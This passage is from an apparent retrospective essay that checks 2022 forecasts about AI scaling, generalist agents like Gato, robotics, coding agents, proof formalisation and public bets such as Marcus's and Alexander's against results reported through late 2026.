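Sutskever, a central figure in the success of large models, came to agree with the sceptics in part. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, mainly because models still generalised far worse than people. A few days later, he added on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He did not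 say what it was or how anyone would recognise it, so his claim remains unresolved.

LeCun announced in the same month that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build AI around world models. He was already saying in May 2022 that scaling was not enough, and his position has been fairly steady since, although Marcus describes him as having turned against language models some months after that date.

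Reasoning models weaken LeCun's argument that token predictors can't search for a plan. R1-Zero produces one token at a time, as GPT-3 did, yet it learned to check its work, drop a failing approach and try another. It does this in text, without the separate world model that LeCun proposed, and it needed reinforcement learning to develop these skills. Results in mathematics don't affect his argument about learning from video.

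### Which versions of "scale is enough" survived

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining will keep improving models | Held | Returns slowed as the scaling laws predicted, but they did not stop |
| The best systems will need only larger pretrained models | Failed | Leading developers added preference training, reinforcement learning and tools |
| Large networks need no built-in symbols (de Freitas) | Partly held | Models solve olympiad problems without tools, but coding agents depend on conventional software |
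| General methods that use more computing power win in the end (Sutton) | Open | Olympiad mathematics supports it, but "in the end" sets no date |
| Solving the remaining "scaling challenges" will deliver AGI (de Freitas) | Open | He defined neither AGI nor a solution, and his list had no end |

Marcus attacked the claim that scale alone was enough. That claim failed, but it had fewer defenders than he suggested. Even de Freitas and the GPT-3 team had called for more than size. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus were still arguing against the idea that "scaling is all you need", years after the leading companies had stopped relying on pretraining alone.

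Marcus's central claim, that scaling language models will not lead to AGI, is also unresolved. He wrote in May 2026 that time had shown he was right, but no developer has pushed pretraining alone to its limit, and none has much reason to try.

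## Did a single network learn to see, talk and act?

DeepMind never built a larger Gato, but other developers kept its central idea, that one network can take in text and images and also produce actions. Gato learned to act from scratch, while later developers usually start with a model already trained on web pages and pictures and then teach it to act. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that also writes and programs, could operate eight different real robots with one set of parameters.

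This shows that one network can do all these things, but not whether learning some of them makes it better at the others. That improvement was the main reason for wanting a generalist in 2022.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Google's RT-2 (2023) is an early example of the newer approach. As Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) describe it in *Making Universal Policies Universal*, its developers wrote robot movements as tokens, as Gato's developers had. But they started with two existing vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and trained them further on robot recordings. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. To control a robot picking up a key, such a model doesn't need to learn from robot recordings what a key looks like.

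Robot recordings were still scarce, so researchers combined existing collections from many kinds of robot into Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023. A network trained on it has to handle different cameras, joints and grippers, and the researchers hope that data from each robot will help it control the others.

DeepMind took the same route. Its game-playing agent SIMA 2 and its Gemini Robotics models are built on Gemini, the language model that displaced Gato. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a later model in this line, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, "a faster model for general purpose robotics" that Google announced on 17 November 2026.

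### The Generalist Embodied Agent

The closest later test of Gato's whole idea came from Apple and Georgia Tech in December 2024. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) took an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.2 million recordings of robot arms, simulated household robots, video games, navigation puzzles and phone screens. More than half of the recordings came from Open X-Embodiment.

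Gato used one token for each joint's movement, while the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) uses two tokens for the whole movement. A small extra network learns two lists of 512 codes each. A code from the first list gives the approximate movement and a code from the second corrects the error, so a pair of codes can express 262,144 different movements.

Gato learned only by imitation. Szot and colleagues also trained their network with reinforcement learning on three sets of simulated tasks, because recordings of experts rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Its success rate at fetching objects in unfamiliar simulated houses rose from 60.5% to 82.5%. But its average Atari score, on a scale where 100 is a human player, fell from 40.3 to 32.7. The extra training did not include Atari, so training on other tasks had made the network worse at it.

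GEA did slightly better than Gato overall. It succeeded on 94.7% of attempts at 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with Gato's 87.0%, though Gato also received the arm's joint positions and may have faced easier starting positions. On the BabyAI puzzles, GEA scored 91.1% to Gato's 93.2%, but it used about a hundredth as many demonstrations. Specialist systems still did much better on some tasks. One trained only on Atari scored 85, compared with GEA's 32.7 on the same scale.

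To measure transfer, Szot and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter version on six domains at once and compared it with copies each trained on a single domain. They concluded that the combined data helped on every test they compared. They also repeated the combined training three times to see how much the scores varied by chance, and these repeats weaken the conclusion.

| Test | One domain only | All domains | All domains, average of three repeats |
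|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching objects in simulated houses | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| Moving objects on a simulated table | 35.5% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Procgen video games | 23.7% | 24.5% | 27.2% |
| Using phone apps | 48.9% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| BabyAI puzzles | 82.1% | 84.7% | 81.7% |

The table-top tasks gained at least eight points either way, and the video games gained a little. On the other three tests the benefit disappeared in the repeats, and the network trained on everything did worse at fetching objects than the one trained on that task alone. The single-domain copies had only one run each, so their scores are uncertain too. Still, another experiment, which trained on two domains at a time, had similar results. Table-top tasks and video games gained a great deal from other data, while fetching and BabyAI did worse when paired with several of the other domains.

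Pretraining mattered much more. When the team gave the same network random starting parameters, success fell from 57% to 9% at fetching, from 48% to zero on the table-top tasks, and from 50.5% to 14.1% on phones. These gaps may exaggerate the benefit, because a network trained from scratch on a reduced data set is a weak baseline. On all five tests, a version with only its vision part pretrained beat one with only its language part pretrained. Text and images had mostly failed to help Gato with new control tasks, but two years later this network benefited most from what it had learned from web pictures.

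### When other tasks and bodies help

In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) investigated why some mixtures of data do harm. They trained one model on both screen tasks and robot tasks, and it did worse than models trained on either alone. They compared how the two kinds of data changed the parameters. Both pushed the parameters in similar directions in the layers near the input, but the directions differed much more in the layers near the output. This makes sense, because understanding a picture and an instruction is similar work in both cases, but clicking has little in common with rotating a gripper.

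They addressed this by having screen and robot tasks share the early layers but use separate late layers. The combined model then outperformed the single-purpose models. But someone has to tell it which kind of task it is doing, so it is really two networks that share their early layers.

Transfer works better between bodies that do the same job. Hoepner and colleagues tested this in BabyAI's grid world with agents that had different sets of moves, such as some that could step diagonally. A shared network predicted the agent's next three views, and a small network for each agent selected the moves that would produce them. Pooling the demonstrations of six agents improved task completion by up to 42.2% over training on one agent's data. Every agent saw the same simple grid, which makes this much easier than pooling data from real robots.

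Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds models for other firms' robots, reports a more practical case. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company's π0.7 model learned to fold clothes from recordings of small, hobby-grade arms, then folded clothes with two industrial arms. Its training data included the industrial arms doing other tasks, but never folding. Gato's team hoped for this kind of transfer, although this is a single task and the company chose the example.

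Physical Intelligence's customers still have to supply data. The service announced in the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lets them upload recordings of their own robots and fine-tune a model on the recordings. The company says its pretrained models substantially reduce the amount of data needed.

### A robot policy 468 times the size of Gato

Gato had to stay small to control its robot arm fast enough. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limit by planning many movements at a time. It used a 552-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to interpret the camera images and the instruction, and trained a separate action network to turn the model's output into a short series of movements. The large model runs once per series, and only a fraction of its parameters are active for each token. On one benchmark, producing a series took 216 milliseconds, compared with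 115 for a model with 2 billion parameters.

The DeepSeek model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so everything it contributed came from its earlier training. It reduced the number of demonstrations the robot needed. On one set of simulated tasks, the DeepSeek model reached 87.8% success with ten demonstrations per task, while the 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% with fifty. When the objects or surroundings changed, the DeepSeek model succeeded 45.1% of the time and the best smaller model 31.3%.

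Size may not fully explain the largest model's advantage. It came from a different developer than the smaller models and received more than twice as many tokens per observation. Among the smaller models, size made little difference in simulated kitchens. With thirty demonstrations, all of them succeeded 22–26% of the time, though they ranged from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. With fifty demonstrations on the first set of tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model caught up with the largest.

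Yu and colleagues also compared a general model with a robot specialist given the same demonstrations, a version of the test that practitioners had wanted from Gato's makers in 2022. A two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in.

| Model that interprets the images | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| General, 2 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
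| From π0.5, pretrained on robot data | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| General, 552 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

The largest model beat the robot specialist by two successes in 25 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. Robot experience seems to have made up for most of the difference in size.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Reed and colleagues wanted Gato to learn new tasks from demonstrations without fine-tuning. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a system that comes close to this. GPT-6 Astra studied the demonstrations supplied with each of several robot benchmarks, wrote a package of notes, reference pictures and small programs, and used it in tests without any change to its parameters. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, this raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

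A critic in *gato as the dawn of early agi* (2022) asked whether a generalist would ever be the best available choice for anything. Astra matched or beat the strongest published result on most of the twelve benchmarks, within the official limits on the number of steps, and nearly doubled the previous best on two. It was also extremely slow. It succeeded more than 97% of the time on one set of simple simulated tasks, but each attempt took nearly an hour and about a dollar's worth of computing, so a factory that already had a good specialist would have no reason to switch.

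The most successful arrangement used two networks. On RoboDojo, a hard benchmark of robot manipulation, a fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time alone and Astra 15.6%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra approved or corrected them, four at a time, the pair succeeded 25.8% of the time. With Astra's package of notes, they reached 54.2%, at about $19 per task. In an online discussion of Gato in May 2022, a DeepMind safety researcher predicted that separate networks using each other as tools would be more useful than one network for everything, which looks right for robots in 2026.

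The team then tried Astra on eight real robots, with no demonstrations and usually an hour per attempt.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things while moving around (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

When Astra had to put a flower into a vase, the gripper's own camera couldn't see the opening, so Astra moved the robot's free arm until that arm's camera could, and then finished the task. Few human demonstrations contain this behavior. On a robot with only one arm, Astra couldn't do this and dropped the flower beside the vase.

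### The forecasts about a larger Gato

In the same May 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times bigger and trained on more, and more varied, data. Another answered with probabilities, and a third made forecasts about any new version that appeared within four months.

| Forecast | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will build a Gato 100 times larger, because it would be too difficult; developers will need to get training data in another way | 95% | Open, correct so far |
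| The same for a Gato 1,000 times larger | 99.9% | Open, correct so far |
| A Gato 1,000 times larger could quickly learn almost any problem of the scale it had trained on | 50% | Open, never tested |
| A Gato ten times larger would no longer be bad at tasks such as captioning | 80% | Open, never tested |
| A new version within four months would have 50–200 billion parameters | 80% | Open, no new version came |
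| That version would beat same-sized, single-game networks at most games | 75% | Open, no new version came |

The forecasts in the top two rows were good, though they had no deadline. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company was scaling Gato up, so there was reason to expect a giant version. The reason given for the forecasts was also right, since developers did turn to another source of data, the web. But the two forecasts should count as roughly one success, because anything that prevents a hundredfold Gato also prevents a thousandfold one.

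Yu and colleagues' system doesn't refute them, even though it has 468 times as many parameters as Gato. Its large model learned from text and images, and only the attached action network learned from robot data.

The remaining forecasts depended on systems that nobody built. GPT-6 Astra learns new tasks quickly, but its training differs too much from Gato's to settle what a larger Gato could have done.

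### Agents that use computers

Computers are much easier for an agent to act on. The screen shows most of what matters exactly, a click always does the same thing, and programmers have written detailed instructions for almost everything. Still, in 2024 GEA chose the correct next action on phones only 57.3% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o with a separate program to locate buttons. If each action independently had that 57.3% chance of success, GEA would finish about 6% of app tasks that need five correct actions in a row.

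The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on whole, real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds on a project only if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

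This rise is more impressive than a similar one on an ordinary benchmark, because a half-finished design is useless to a client and earns no credit on the index. But completing 41% of projects doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote jobs. A job also involves finding out what the client wants, taking responsibility for the result and noticing which projects have gone wrong. Because the agent fails on 59% of projects, someone needs to check all of them.

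These agents do much of what people hoped Gato would do, but they came from language models. Their developers trained them to act mainly through text, code and reinforcement learning, and made little use of recordings like those Gato learned from.

### Why robots are behind

Models clearly do better on screens than in the physical world, though no single index compares the two. One model can complete a fifth of a set of paid freelance projects but fail every time to put a plug in a socket. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) links this pattern to Moravec's paradox, the old observation that problems people solve without thinking, such as seeing and moving, are often the hardest for machines. The paradox doesn't explain why the gap exists. People usually blame a shortage of data, slow models, poor hardware or the consequences of mistakes, and the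 experiments of 2026 allow a rough test of each explanation.

There is good evidence that training data matters. Astra, which had no demonstrations, failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug. The robots that Yu and colleagues trained on demonstrations of a similar task succeeded four to nine times out of ten, even with a 2-billion-parameter model. The comparison is loose because the robots and plugs differed. Still, general knowledge was clearly not enough for Astra, and training on demonstrations helped much smaller models. Collecting demonstrations takes a lot of human work, because a person has to steer the robot through each one.

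Slow responses explain much of Astra's trouble but little of the other systems'. A simulator can pause while the model computes its next action, but real objects, such as a rolling cup, keep moving. Yu and colleagues' largest model responded in well under a second and still failed in seven of fifteen attempts when the charger or socket had moved. It took longer to respond than their two smaller models but finished the task fastest because it aligned the plug better.

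The arms and grippers can't be the main obstacle to plugging in a charger, because people had steered the same arms through the task to record the demonstrations. The cameras are a more plausible weakness. A person steering a robot can usually look at the scene directly, while the model has only the camera images, like the single-armed robot with the flower.

How easily an agent can recover from mistakes may matter most. In simulation, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%, when the team allowed ten times as many steps, because Astra could notice a failed grasp and try again. Even in simulation, it couldn't recover from some failures, such as knocking over a cup and spilling the liquid. Real robots also wear out and have to stop when they push too hard, so they get fewer chances to retry, whereas a programming agent can restore yesterday's files.

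The same difference slows training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics relies on many attempts at each problem, which are easy to run. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that attempts in the physical world may be hard to run and reset, and that accurate simulators may be unavailable. For example, a robot practising clearing a table sixteen times needs someone to lay the table again after each attempt.

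Investors expect these problems to be solved. In October 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion. The article also included the comment that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

### Verdicts on the generalist agent

| Area | Claim from 2022 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
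| Multimodality | One network can handle text, images and actions | Held | GPT-6 Astra does all three, and so did GEA in 2024 |
| Transfer | A broadly trained network can learn many further tasks from little data | Partly held | Pretraining on text and images greatly reduces the demonstrations needed, but control tasks help one another only sometimes |
| Digital action | Scaling up Gato's basic approach can produce a useful general-purpose agent | Partly held | Agents now complete paid projects, but developers built them from language models and added reinforcement learning |
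| Robotics | The same approach can extend towards any task and any robot body | Open | The claim had no deadline; one model can run many robots, but not yet quickly or dependably |

Reed and colleagues claimed only that broad training would help with new tasks, and they did not say which part of the training would help. If they had claimed that training on Atari games helps a robot stack blocks, the verdict on transfer would be "failed".

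## Tasks that AI was said to be unable to do

The weakness of robots supports one of five predictions that Gary Marcus made on 31 May 2022, just after Elon Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's forecast and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined in, and three days later the offer stood at $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk did not accept, so the two sides never agreed on a judge or on the details of the tests.

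| In 2029, AI will not be able to... | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | Open, likely to fail |
| "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations" | Open, likely to fail |
| "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Open, may well hold |
| "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", given a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert | Open, depends on what "bug-free" means |
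| "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that software can check | Open, close to failing |

An ability that exists in 2026 will presumably still exist in 2029, so a demonstration today could already refute any of these predictions. It would have to match their wording, but Marcus put no numbers on "reliably", "competent" and "arbitrary", the words that determine how much success is enough. His definition of AGI in the same letter requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which suggests that AI has to do about as well as a person who is good at the task. In June 2024 he added that a single system must pass three of the tests, because three separate systems would not be general.

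### Films and novels

Leading models can now take in video and the whole text of a long novel, so the remaining dispute is about how good their answers are. Marcus wanted answers about the characters, their conflicts and their motives, and for novels he wanted them to go "beyond the literal text". The implicature test measures this ability on a small scale. GPT-4 matched the average person on it in 2023, but the questions were about exchanges two lines long. In a novel, a reader may have to connect a remark with something that happened 200 pages earlier.

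A famous book makes a poor test because the model has probably seen reviews and student essays about it in pretraining. A fair test needs a new novel, questions from someone who has read it, and a pass mark. Most human readers would get a few questions wrong, and people will disagree about whether a model is reliable if it answers 95 of 100 correctly but invents a character in one of its wrong answers.

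Forecasters thought early on that the claim about novels would fail. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed a 99% chance that AI would pass the novel test before 2030, and a 96% chance that it would manage more than two of Marcus's five tasks. With three years left and only the error rate in dispute, these forecasts still seem about right for novels, and AI is probably almost as close to passing the film test.

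### Cooking and code

The cooking task extends Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's benchmark of making a cup of coffee. "Competent" is a modest standard that plenty of people who cook badly would meet, but working in an "arbitrary kitchen" is hard. Marcus pointed out that every home is different and has its own dangers, while engineers have made roads fairly similar from town to town. Robots in 2026 could pick up and place rigid objects, but they often failed when someone moved the objects, and a spilled liquid could end an attempt. A robot that makes good omelettes in its developer's own kitchen would be a near miss.

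Coding agents now produce programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but some of the most impressive cases are ports, in which an agent rewrites an existing program in another programming language. The old program fully defines what the new one should do, and its tests reveal most mistakes. A non-expert who asks for "an app to book tennis courts" leaves almost everything unspecified, including what should happen if two people book the same court at the same moment or if a member cancels after paying. The agent has to ask or guess, and a bad guess is a bug to the user even if the program runs exactly as written.

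Computer games offer some evidence on whether AI can build something from a short description. *Hurtling through 2026*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks a set of predictions about them. Its author suspected that most of the games sold as almost entirely AI-made had needed more human help than a one-paragraph prompt, but thought that a good agent could probably now meet the easier of two standards from such a prompt. The harder standard was an original ten-hour text adventure as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*. According to two AI models that the author consulted, nobody had met it yet.

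"Bug-free" is the most demanding word on Marcus's list. One bug per thousand lines would leave about ten in the shortest program that would qualify. Tests can find bugs but can't prove that none remain, so a strict judge could reject almost any program, including programs by good human teams. A question on the prediction market Manifold uses "'reasonably' bug-free" instead. Traders give it an 80% chance, according to the Manifold page for a related question, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*. Marcus's claim will probably turn out wrong under Manifold's wording, but it could hold under his own.

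### Converting published proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that software can check it, including the obvious steps that mathematicians usually leave to the reader. The person or program doing this first states the theorem in Lean and defines every object it mentions. Each step of the proof must then follow from the axioms or from results that Lean has already checked, many of which are in a shared library called Mathlib. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as typed, but not that this statement matches the one in the original paper, so someone has to compare the two.

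The best evidence against Marcus's claim concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard began formalising a proof in Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude formalised a proof in Lean in 11 days. The run started on 7 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

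Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and of which ones depend on which. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, each repeating roughly this cycle:

1. The agent consults the graph and picks a statement that still needs a proof.
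2. It searches plain-language descriptions of the existing theorems for any it can reuse.
3. It writes a proof in Lean, and Lean accepts or rejects it.
4. Other agents can use an accepted theorem in their own proofs.

The finished proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The human mathematical guidance was occasional instructions from one researcher about what to do next, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it.

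Buzzard thought the result added nothing to mathematics, because he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right. But he thought that if AI could formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it could start formalising new research as it appears. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes both opinions and gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for a comparable Claude model. At that price, the six billion tokens in the run would cost $300,000, not counting the text the agents read. By comparison, Buzzard had £1 million for five years of work.

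Formalising one very hard theorem does not show that an AI can formalise an arbitrary one. Anthropic chose the theorem, and Claude followed a simplified account of the proof that experts had written in 1995. Buzzard said in *FLT*, on his blog Xena, that it was the last unformalised theorem on a well-known list of 100, so researchers had been preparing for it for years. An ordinary paper gets much less attention. *AIProver* (2026), which introduces a cheaper formalisation agent, explains that research proofs depend on long chains of definitions and lemmas that are often missing from the libraries. An agent must build that missing mathematics before it can start on the proof.

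Other researchers have tried to formalise ordinary papers. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that formalised the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven proofs needed no axioms beyond Lean's own. The system also exposed a gap in a published STOC proof. Some published proofs are wrong, so no system could faithfully convert "arbitrary" proofs and have them all pass the check. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tested another system on 20 papers, but all of them were about optimization.

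Two tests of this claim define "arbitrary" quite differently. For the Manifold question on proofs, an AI must be able to convert at least 75% of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the mathematics sections of arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Marcus later accepted a test in which the AI must convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 75% of papers would have about a 0.3% chance of passing Marcus's test, and it would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. However, his test is easier in one respect, because it excludes papers that rely on too much unformalised mathematics.

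New AI discoveries checked in Lean don't settle the question. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that a certain kind of map can always be reversed. The counterexample is a map that sends three different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that the result had been checked in Lean by the next morning. The discovery matters more than most formalisations, but there was no published proof to convert, and confirming a counterexample can take far less work than translating a long argument.

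Someone looking for new results can also discard the failures, while a system that has to convert whatever paper it receives can't. The mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to help settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. It kept giving him incorrect proofs, and he put the correct parts into the next prompt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes his work and quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

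Marcus ordered his five tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. AI is now close to doing the last task, while cooking seems to be the one it is furthest from doing.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet made financial sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% confident of winning. Marcus and Brundage said that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

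Four of the five tasks from 2022 are on the new list. The two men dropped cooking because they didn't want the result to depend on progress in hardware. They made the film task stricter by requiring the system to follow the plot twists of a film that is new to it, know when to laugh, and summarise the story without spoilers or inventions. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they made it easier by changing it to the 20-paper test. The code task kept its wording, including "bug-free".

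The six new tasks are:

- writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays that could win an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

The last three must involve little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at any three of the ten, so Marcus could win even if AI fails only at prizewinning books, prizewinning screenplays and bug-free code. Marcus no longer seems able to count on AI failing the discovery task. *AIProver* mentions that OpenAI's AI resolved the Navier–Stokes conjecture, a famous problem about fluid flow. Few discoveries would be better candidates, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the judges would have to decide how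 much human help was involved.

The terms are more carefully written than those of 2022. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. A task counts even if nobody has tried it, as long as AI could do it at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The Fermat run used $300,000 of output tokens, which would fit within that limit.

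The bet is unresolved. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted the forecast as correct and wrote that the number solved was "maybe" zero, but this was his own count, not the panel's.

### Demonstrations and reliability

Sceptics' standard reply to an impressive result is that one success doesn't show that a system is reliable. In his letter to Musk, Marcus connected this to his point that a system that does well in a demonstration can still fail in unusual situations. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla that its owner had "summoned" by remote control had crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. On these grounds, Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere without a human driver, in 2022 or 2023,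 and he was right.

The reply is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. According to Marcus, AI agents were still unreliable at the end of 2025, and even the best agent of November 2026 failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The objection that neural networks are unreliable is much weaker where their output is easy to check. Claude's agents presumably wrote many faulty proofs while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean rejected them, so the mistakes wasted time and money without getting into the result. Combining an unreliable network with a reliable checker can make a reliable system, and Marcus could fairly say that he recommended this kind of hybrid in 2022. Films and novels have no such checker, and ordinary programs have only tests, which catch only some bugs.

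The reply can also be used to dismiss any result. Unless someone specifies how often a system must succeed, a sceptic can call every success a mere demonstration, much as an enthusiast can blame every failure on a model being too small. The 20-paper test avoids this because it sets in advance the result that would change Marcus's mind.

### LeCun's object on a table

In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun argued that nobody could make a machine intelligent by training it purely on text, because text contains so little of what people know about the world. His example was that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text anywhere explained this because it is so obvious, and he said that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this".

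LeCun's example failed within a year, when the first version of ChatGPT, which learned from text, could predict that a phone resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun was probably right that writers seldom state this rule, but a model can learn it without an explicit statement. Many stories describe people carrying trays, or dragging furniture and spilling the drinks on it, and a model that predicts such passages well has to pick up some of the regularity behind them.

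The original question no longer works as a test, because LeCun's interview and the arguments about it are now on the web. A tester would have to change the details, for instance by asking what happens to a full glass when someone jerks the tablecloth.

LeCun has kept the broader claim. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he called for systems that learn "intuitive physics" from video, and a May 2025 interview in which he said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. That claim is still unresolved, because a model can correctly describe what happens to a phone on a table and still be unable to control a robot that has to catch the phone.

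### Alexander's bet on image prompts

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that DALL-E 2's tendency to mix up the parts of a scene would disappear "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied in June 2022 that the model made these errors because it lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general AI. The two bet $100 on it.

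Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven holding a key in its beak. Another asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Robots could replace people in the images because some generators refused to draw humans. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

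| Date | System | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Branwen |

In September 2022, Alexander counted three passes and announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. He had judged the images himself and accepted some that were nearly correct, although the standard was "correct in every particular". His readers objected, and Surge's professional labellers agreed with them. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the farmer's red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited for the deadline.

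Even the strict version of the test was lenient, because one correct image in ten was enough to pass a prompt. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reports that nine of ten images were right for the prompt about a cat in a top hat but only two of ten for the farmer, and both prompts counted as passes. A generator with a 10% chance of getting each image right would pass a prompt about 65% of the time. This leniency hardly mattered by June 2025, when ChatGPT produced all five scenes on the first try.

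Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of a few months was wrong, since Surge still passed only two of the five prompts in January 2024. Vitor could still object based on the word "truly", because the winning system made mistakes when Alexander asked it for one picture with a lipsticked fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key.

### Caplan's bet on exam grades

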